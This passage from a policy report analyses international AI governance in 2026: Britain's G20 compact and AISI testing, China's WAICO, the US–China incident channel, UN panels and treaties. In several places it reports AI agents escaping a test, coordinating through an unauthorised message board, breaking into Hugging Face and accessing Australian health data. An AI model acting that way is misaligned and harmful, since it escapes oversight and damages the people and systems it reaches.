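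| Benefit: AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Very little about models that others publish |

Nobody can yet deliver the first guardrail because, according to the letter quoted by Faisal, there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Governments can promise to keep humans in control, but for now that can only mean that developers watch for bad behaviour and can shut a system down. The third guardrail goes furthest. Burnham suggested to the MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies, where they could see models that nobody outside has used. That would be close to a right of inspection, but the experts would need an invitation from the companies.

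Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. This offer may be more useful than the compact. Most governments could not build such an institute in a year, and a country without its own testers could ask AISI for its findings. But AISI has limited staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. AISI also gets the models under agreements with their developers, so it may not be free to share everything it learns.

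AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

### How the others responded

Neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly replied to the compact by 4 December, so far as news reports show. Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails in September, and Burnham may have had this in mind when he told the MPs that there were none, "to use President Trump's phrase". He added that it mattered that everyone spoke the same language. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a week after the UN General Assembly, Trump published a White House accord in which six American companies made voluntary safety commitments. Trump therefore accepts some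 safeguards when the White House sets them.

China's silence is harder to interpret. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which suggests a general interest in safety but doesn't commit it to a new British text.

The companies were the most receptive. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he addressed the MPs. He said people in the industry had told him intervention was needed because development was speeding up without guardrails. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, asked whether the companies would follow his principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham described the companies' worries in reply but cited no commitment from them.

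On 4 December companies supported a different British text, a set of ten principles for AI. The principles came from talks between AI leaders whom King Charles had gathered at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on world affairs, drew them up. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they require humans always to control AI and AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design". George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, welcomed the principles and said safety should set the pace of progress. Hassabis called for about ten times as much money and talent for safety research.

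It is unclear whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that company staff contributed, and adds that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The gathering is good evidence that Britain can bring the right people together, but it does little to show that they will accept anything enforceable.

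### An honest broker?

Burnham went further in September, saying that Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain would need the negotiating parties to trust it, and having something they want would help.

Britain has the expertise to serve as a technical evaluator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can play this role because it does not belong to either AI superpower. They suggest that it work on ways to verify that a developer or a country is keeping its promises, and on methods for tracing what AI agents do. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a verification method that the other invented, but both might consider a British one, especially if AISI publishes how it works and lets American and Chinese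 engineers try to break it.

The claim is weaker politically. Britain relies on the United States for intelligence and much of its defence. Like the United States, it refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, whatever its reasons, and AISI can test closed American models only as long as Washington permits it. Chinese officials could fairly ask whether AISI would publish a finding that embarrassed the White House if doing so could end its access to the next model. They might also suspect that American agencies would receive anything AISI learned about a Chinese system. AISI has not needed China's permission to test Chinese models so far, since anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but it would need permission to examine what Chinese developers have not released.

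Britain is also asking the world for rules that it lacks at home. A country such as South Africa can say that OpenAI would ignore its law. Britain has less of an excuse, because DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, has its headquarters in London. The bill that Burnham promised to pass in November would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. As his office describes it, the bill gives nobody the power to demand a model or an incident report from an AI developer. If Parliament required DeepMind to provide both, Burnham could take a working example to the G20. The likely drawback is that Google would move some sensitive work to California, where it already has most of its computers.

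The G20 is an awkward place to agree a compact on frontier AI because it includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and usually works by consensus. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders adopted a declaration over its objections, although Argentina did not endorse it. Burnham could in theory do the same in Manchester. But the other countries could pursue most of the subjects in the Johannesburg declaration without American help, whereas a compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the government with power over most of the developers.

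### Both great powers, or whoever is willing

AISI's own letter gives the best reason to insist on American and Chinese participation. The letter raises concerns about AI companies using models to build other models internally, before customers see the result. Nearly all of that work takes place in the United States and China, so an agreement among other countries would not cover it. AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives a further reason to include China. If Chinese developers openly release capabilities within months of American developers learning to safeguard them, rules for American companies alone would help only briefly. A developer that slowed down under such rules would also lose ground to one that did not.

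The case for starting with willing governments is mostly that they could act sooner and agree on stronger wording. If AISI's directors are right, a lot could happen before November 2027. A text that every G20 member can accept may resemble the one from New Delhi, which nearly everyone signed because it committed them to almost nothing. Willing governments could adopt AISI's standards next spring and use them in their own testing and purchasing. OpenAI and Anthropic showed some readiness to deal with such a group when they signed the declaration from President Macron's meeting in November 2026. Britain signed too, although it had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration the year before. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027. A convention could enter into force among a few states and let others join later.

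Each argument is right about different guardrails. Common tests and incident reports from companies' own markets can proceed without Washington or Beijing, and waiting for them would waste a year. Placing experts inside American companies and limiting self-improving AI require the cooperation of the United States, and of China as well if the limits are to last. Burnham would therefore do better to split the compact than to take all four guardrails to a consensus body. At the G20, he could propose one modest item that both powers might accept. The most promising is a duty on governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, since American and Chinese officials were already discussing a channel for that in September. The Miami summit will give an early indication, because the United States is hosting it and can decide whether the leaders discuss the British standards at all.

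## China as an alternative leader

A global compact on frontier AI would need China's support, but China is also promoting an organization of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. In September, China and the United States agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. China might therefore lead other countries in place of the United States, or settle the main questions with the United States and leave other countries out.

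A country needs more than size to lead. Japan was able to lead the Pacific trade pact because the other members had already accepted most of the text, wanted Japanese customers, saw Japan cutting its own tariffs, and had little reason to fear its leadership. A leader on AI safety would similarly need a programme that other countries accept, resources to share, rules that bind it too, and the other countries' trust.

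### What China has proposed

China began making proposals for international AI governance before the United States withdrew its support. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its principles included respect for national sovereignty and wider access to AI under the UN. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution with more than 140 co-sponsors, who asked for help with training and infrastructure in developing countries and for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries. The last request was probably aimed partly at American export controls on chips.

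Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed WAICO in a speech in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through shared data, computing, open-source software and training. One point, on safety, calls on governments to assess risks, build a system for testing models, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. These measures resemble what Norway and Finland asked governments to do in September 2026, but the plan is not binding and sets no threshold at which a developer has to stop.

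Many governments want the capacity-building that China is offering. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If leadership is judged by whether others accept a country's programme, China does well with governments, at least on access to AI.

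### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is therefore not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

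*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 countries. Sixteen are in Asia (which includes Russia in this list), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. No EU member state is on the list, nor are Britain, Japan, India, Singapore, Nigeria or Egypt.

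The agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). It is unclear whether a third country had ratified by early December, so WAICO may not yet exist in law.

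The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) analyses the agreement article by article. A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present. Members try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could then pass a decision. The other members could therefore outvote China, though those that rely most on Chinese technology and money may hesitate to do so.

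The agreement does not fix a budget. The Council is to set each member's yearly contribution according to its class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That union's scale has ten classes and an extra one for the poorest members. WAICO may also earn money from projects and, with the Council's approval, accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals. China will probably pay a large share at first because it is the host and sponsor.

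Magliveras sees a danger in the low threshold. If WAICO had only three members, two would be enough for a quorum, and the organization would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

### Access to AI and frontier risk

WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks together and promoting safe AI, but its members gave it little to do about frontier models. The functions Magliveras lists are matching countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, building skills, aligning rules and standards, supporting open-source work, and cooperating with the UN and other organisations. None covers testing models or reporting incidents, although the work on standards could eventually include safety tests.

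| | Access and development | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Training, infrastructure, fair treatment in business | General support for safe systems |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Computing, data, open-source software, training | Proposals for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Technology matching, skills, open-source cooperation | A general aim, with no testing or incident-reporting function |

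China has some resources to share. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that China has offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. Spread evenly over WAICO's other 37 founders, that would be about 135 places each, enough to help a small ministry but not to build an AI industry. China has far less computing power than the United States and cannot make enough advanced chips for itself, so it has few to give away.

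Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested that China had done more to build capacity through its open-weight models than through diplomatic commitments. A university in Lusaka can download DeepSeek's weights without permission, whereas foreigners lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of an American order. The participants reported that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. They also noticed that Chinese developers, under commercial pressure, had begun to release some models in stages and were becoming less open.

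Access and safety conflict most over open models. British testers found that the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. Openness has made China popular, but nobody can recall published weights, even if a future Chinese model gives real help with a pathogen. To lead on both access and safety, a country would need a rule for when developers should withhold weights, and China has not proposed one internationally.

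China has begun some work on testing AI models. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to share benchmarks and the means of evaluating models. The initiative might complement the existing network of testing institutes, or the two might end up with different tests.

### Rules and developers inside China

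Chinese officials can keep a generative AI service off the market, whereas a developer in Europe can release a model without permission from the EU's AI Office. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most chatbots.

Most of the required tests concern content, especially political content. For example, a 2024 technical standard has companies prepare a bank of questions that a model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. This gives companies practice in evaluating their models, but a model could pass and still be capable of attacking a power grid. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover dangerous models that developers use only internally,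 a gap that European law largely shares.

Chinese guidance increasingly addresses frontier AI risks. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and AI assistance with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It creates no legal duties. Tanner and colleagues report that the main categories of risk in international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. Their participants disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Some thought officials would act only on evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American actions and models had already begun to change officials' minds.

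Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of American developers. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, went further in July 2025 with a framework of "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Foreigners can check such promises only on models with published weights.

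China regulates its own companies, sometimes strictly, but it has not accepted binding international rules. It signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations. It did not sign the ministers' statement on severe risks in Seoul, and it was absent from the September 2026 call for control and the November declaration in Paris. China has joined statements of shared aims more readily than texts with detailed requests about testing. There are few cases, however, and who organised each meeting may explain the pattern as much as the wording does.

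### How other countries see Chinese leadership

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in founding WAICO and said the organisation could become a leading institution for global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same audience that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Founding membership has some value for a government that had no part in the G7's code of conduct or the network of safety institutes, even before WAICO does any work.

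A country can join WAICO without taking China's side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, in June, a month before it signed up to WAICO in Shanghai. In September it signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, as did Kenya and South Africa, two other founding members of WAICO. These governments seem to be keeping their options open, which is sensible when either superpower might cut them off.

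Governments' enthusiasm for WAICO also has limits. Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced its membership before the ceremony. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many more governments were willing to attend than to sign. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments.

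Europeans are warier. Magliveras, who is Greek, expects that some states will never join because they already have binding rules, as the EU does. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default. Members could adopt those standards without pressure, since a country that learns AI from Chinese trainers and runs Chinese models will probably also test them with Chinese methods.

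In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. That year, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy concerns, and Australia banned it from government devices. Governments that ban a Chinese chatbot from their own devices are unlikely to let a Chinese-led organisation inspect their AI developers.

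### The US–China agreement of September 2026

China's other route to influence is direct talks with the United States. The two governments held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their May summit in Beijing prepared the way for a new agreement on AI. Shortly before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The results of the visit came out on 26 September, four days after Trump spoke at the UN against global control of AI.

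China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

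A communication channel between the American and Chinese governments could be useful even if neither had promised to do anything about AI safety. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A prompt call from American officials could prevent a dangerous response, but the developer would first have to tell them about the accident.

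The two governments left most practical questions open. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether a serious incident would include a stolen model, an escaped agent that did no damage, or a model that deceived its developer during training. Each side has a reason to report as little as possible, because a warning could reveal what its best models can do.

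A communication channel also works only if officials answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The military memorandum agreed in September may help, but it cannot guarantee that officials will answer.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the US-China dialogue on 10 November, the day after he took part in Macron's meeting on AI safety. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer version of the article, reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. But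 Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Sharing testing methods is a modest step, because neither side has to show the other a model. It still seems inconsistent with the White House's request, made in the week of Xi's visit, that American developers keep new models from British testers. China may get useful advice about testing, but there is no sign that its testers will get the early access to American models that British testers have.

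Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. It is unclear whether the November dialogue settled who runs the channel or whether the channel was working by early December.

### Has American withdrawal handed China the lead?

People who expect China to lead argue that international bodies need a sponsor to pay for staff, propose texts and persuade hesitant governments. If the United States no longer does this for AI, they expect officials from smaller countries to turn to whoever offers them help, and so to train with Chinese experts, build on Chinese models and adopt the standards that come with them. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day write binding rules and bring them to the UN, where they could become a basis for wider regulation. In their view, other countries would already be following Chinese rules by the time the United States came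 back.

The argument for China as an alternative leader is fairly convincing on standards and access. Many of WAICO's members have little AI capability of their own, as SESEC points out, so the first institution to bring them training and test software may influence them for years. The United States has offered its partners a place in American supply chains, which is less useful to a country with no chip industry and no money to buy chips.

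The timing weakens the claim that American withdrawal prompted China's bid to lead AI governance. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and secured a UN resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, while the United States was still sponsoring resolutions and summits. China would probably have founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) even if the United States had signed the Paris summit declaration, because it was responding to a demand for access to AI that the Western safety summits had largely ignored. American withdrawal made China's offer more attractive.

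Leading on access is also different from leading on frontier safety. A country can send engineers to Shanghai for training and still use Britain's testing software, and Kenya's double membership suggests that governments see no contradiction. The EU has binding rules on testing before release, and Britain has more experience of working with foreign developers on such tests. China could catch up quickly by opening some of its unreleased models to foreign evaluators. This would be far more persuasive than another declaration, but China has not proposed it so far.

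### Would a deal between the two powers be enough?

Because nearly all frontier training takes place in the United States and China, some people conclude that only an agreement between them matters. On this view, the two could set limits, verify each other's compliance and present the result to other countries, which would have little choice but to accept it. The time those countries' diplomats now spend on declarations would have been wasted.

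Nuclear weapons treaties offer a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before bringing it to other states, but other states still influenced it. Ireland had been urging such a treaty at the UN since 1958, and countries without nuclear weapons won promises of peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. In 1976 a group of scientific experts, set up on a Swedish proposal, began working on ways to detect secret nuclear tests from the tremors they cause. These methods already existed when the test-ban treaty was adopted two decades later, in 1996.

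Work on AI verification could take a similar course. If Washington and Beijing eventually want limits, they will need tests that both trust, and other countries can develop those tests in the meantime. Tanner and colleagues' participants also saw bilateral and multilateral diplomacy as complements. They doubted that the 2026 General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two powers cooperated on specific issues, such as incidents involving open-weight models. If they are right, a working US–China channel would give other coalitions more to do.

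The current agreement is also far from a settlement, because it contains no known limit on either country's developers. The two governments might agree to warn each other of accidents while still racing to develop AI, which would make war less likely but would not make the models safer.

The United States and China also have different interests from other countries. Each wants early warning of dangers to itself, and neither has publicly promised to pass warnings on to a third country. When an agent from OpenAI, an American company, got into Australian health data, Australia would have learned nothing from a hotline between Washington and Beijing. It therefore still needs incident reports from companies and friendly governments. It could also ask to receive the alerts that the two powers send each other, at least when an incident might spread.

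## United Nations bodies and treaties: when others can act over an American objection

Australia has no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing, but its vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as either of theirs. Whether such votes achieve anything depends on an institution's decision rule, which sets how many states must agree and whether a single state can block a decision.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Who can block it alone | What it can produce |
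|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly vote | More votes for than against, or two-thirds on major questions | Nobody | New UN bodies, reports and requests to governments |
| Consensus | No objection from any member | Every member | Whatever all the members accept |
| Security Council vote | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Britain, China, France, Russia, the United States | Orders that bind every UN member |
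| Opt-in treaty | A set number of ratifications | Usually nobody | Legal duties for the states that join |

The decisions that are hardest to block also put the least pressure on an unwilling state. The General Assembly can outvote the United States, but it can mostly only make recommendations to governments. The Security Council has the power to order inspections of American data centres, but the United States would veto such an order.

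### The vote on the scientific panel

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, although it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and lost 114 to 1.

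By February 2026 the United States had hardened its attitude to the panel. It asked for a recorded vote on the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had recommended as members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China.

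The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Her objection did not affect the appointments, and the 40 experts began their three-year terms that month. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so support was less broad than it appears from the margin, but the Assembly counts only votes for and against.

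The vote also showed that when governments from every region help select a panel, it gains wide support but will include people whom some of those governments distrust. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour, then urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

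### The first report and the Geneva session

The panel's job is to synthesize existing research in an annual report. Its co-chairs presented the first one in July 2026 in Geneva, at the opening session of the Global Dialogue. In *Setting the Scene*, a United Nations transcript of that session, Guterres drew three warnings from the report. The first is that AI systems increasingly act with little human oversight, while institutions are built to govern machines that follow commands. The second is that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent. The third is that machine-generated lies can now persuade people as effectively as the truth.

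The report matters more for who produced it than for its findings, which would not surprise anyone who works at a testing institute. A ministry in Nairobi or Hanoi that distrusts a British or Chinese assessment can use one from a panel that includes experts from every region and that its own government could vote on.

The panel can also work faster than its annual reporting schedule suggests. In September, as the General Assembly opened, it published a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they attacked Hugging Face in July. That two-month turnaround is quick for the UN, but the panel has no legal power to make OpenAI hand over its logs.

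The Dialogue has less to do. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls it a "non-negotiating format", in which governments, companies and researchers meet for two days a year to compare what they do and discuss the panel's findings. Nearly 4,000 people took part in Geneva, under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Guterres told the participants that the world needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, but the Dialogue has no procedure for adopting either.

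Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to prepare a "Roadmap" for governments to negotiate, with a shared framework for testing frontier models as its first annex. The General Assembly could start the negotiations by majority vote, but testers would still need access to the models. The Dialogue meets again in New York in 2027.

The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff. This protects it somewhat from the United States, which is responsible for 22% of the regular budget and can do more damage by withholding payment than by voting against it. It also means a few donors decide how much the Dialogue can do. The same will be true of the Global Fund for AI that Guterres said he would recommend to pay for skills, data and computing in poorer countries. More than 20 governments have nominated centres for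 a related training network, which also doesn't need American approval.

### Consensus and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed rules for them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

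Many countries supported stronger rules on AI weapons in late 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador had just proposed that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate a draft protocol (an additional treaty) by 2028. A clear majority of members backed the proposal at their meeting in Geneva on 16 November.

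Løvold, who supports a treaty, followed how the wording changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

- Early in the week, the proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
- By Friday afternoon, it was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand.
- Overnight, the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
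- At about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Experts now have two years to draft a text. The members did not decide whether it will be legally binding or whether it will prohibit anything, and any one of them can block the result.

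American support would not have rescued the proposal. In Løvold's account, the United States and Russia both weakened the text during the week, but the final objections came from Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. When a decision requires consensus, a government that doesn't want a treaty can often let another government object. The same could happen in the G20, where Britain wants agreement on its AI compact but Russia could refuse even if the United States softened its position.

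When a few states block a treaty in a body that works by consensus, the majority can take it to a body that votes. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days with more than 150 votes in favor, and it entered into force the next year. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take the same route. They would probably get a clear treaty, but without the United States and Russia, two of the countries whose weapons worry them most.

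### The Security Council on frontier AI

France called the Security Council's 23 September 2026 meeting on AI safety risks while it held the Council's presidency, which changes every month. The United States could not have vetoed the meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions.

France still had to explain why AI belonged on the agenda of a body responsible for international peace and security. Seven months earlier, the American representative had told the UN to concentrate on peace and security instead of new technologies. France argued that frontier models had become a matter of peace and security. Its reason, as the Center on International Cooperation summarises it, was that AI puts dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry within reach of more people.

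Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke before the governments. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him calling the dangers "real and imminent". He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made similar requests. The Australian break-in supported their case. It happened in June, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), but the public learned of it only on the day of the meeting.

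The meeting was a briefing, so there was no vote. If someone had proposed binding controls, the United States would not have been the only state to oppose them. According to Xinhua's report in Chinese, the French foreign minister asked for common rules under the UN, and the British foreign secretary asked for more openness from AI companies. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international talks should work by consensus. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. The United States, Russia and China might therefore each veto an order to let inspectors into AI companies. Even if a later American president supported the order, Russia and China could still veto it.

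The Security Council can act when the United States wants it to. In 2004, after the American president had asked for it, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which ordered every country to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could conceivably pass a similar order about AI and biological weapons, since Trump has said he wants to use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. Such an order would bind even countries that never joined an AI treaty, which no other route can do, but other governments could not pass it without Washington's agreement.

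Other countries can keep putting AI on the Security Council's agenda. The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a meeting about AI and drones in war, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). At such meetings, the permanent members have to explain themselves in public, and experts like Bengio can address governments. However, another round of speeches by the Council's 15 members will not establish what a model can do.

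### The Council of Europe's convention

A treaty can take effect over one country's objection if its drafters set a low threshold for entry into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The threshold does not depend on the ratifying countries' economic size or computing power, so the United States cannot block the convention by staying out.

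The Council of Europe's AI convention had not entered into force by late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and the United States. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

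The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification should count towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. Four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three members. No EU country has signed separately, which leaves 15 candidates on the current list, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Albania and San Marino. Even if enough of them had ratified in the first days of December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

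All of this delay can be explained without the United States. The Pacific trade pact received its six required ratifications within eight months of signing because each government wanted its exporters to get the lower tariffs. Norway gains very little by ratifying the AI convention this year rather than next, because it can already apply the same principles at home and ratification wins Norwegian companies no customers.

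The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it, so its signature has little effect now. It must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but has none of a member's other duties, and it can end even that obligation by announcing that it will not join. The October list shows no such announcement. To ratify, a president would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

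The United States obtained looser wording on private companies in the convention, but this has affected the other signatories less than it might have. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, and Norway has promised to apply them too. Ukraine chose to take other measures instead.

The convention does little for AI safety coordination. Its parties must identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. They may exempt activities that protect national security. The convention does not require developers to let foreign institutes test their models. If it enters into force, its members will have a binding text, regular meetings and a way to admit any country in the world, which would help if they later want to add a protocol on frontier models.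 That protocol would bind American developers only through the laws of the places where they sell.

### Evidence without access

A majority of the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI over United States opposition, but the majority could not give the panel access to unreleased models. Even British testers need developers' consent for that access, and a UN panel would find consent harder to get. The panel has no large testing staff to offer developers in return and no market it could close to them, and developers would worry about their secrets reaching 193 governments.

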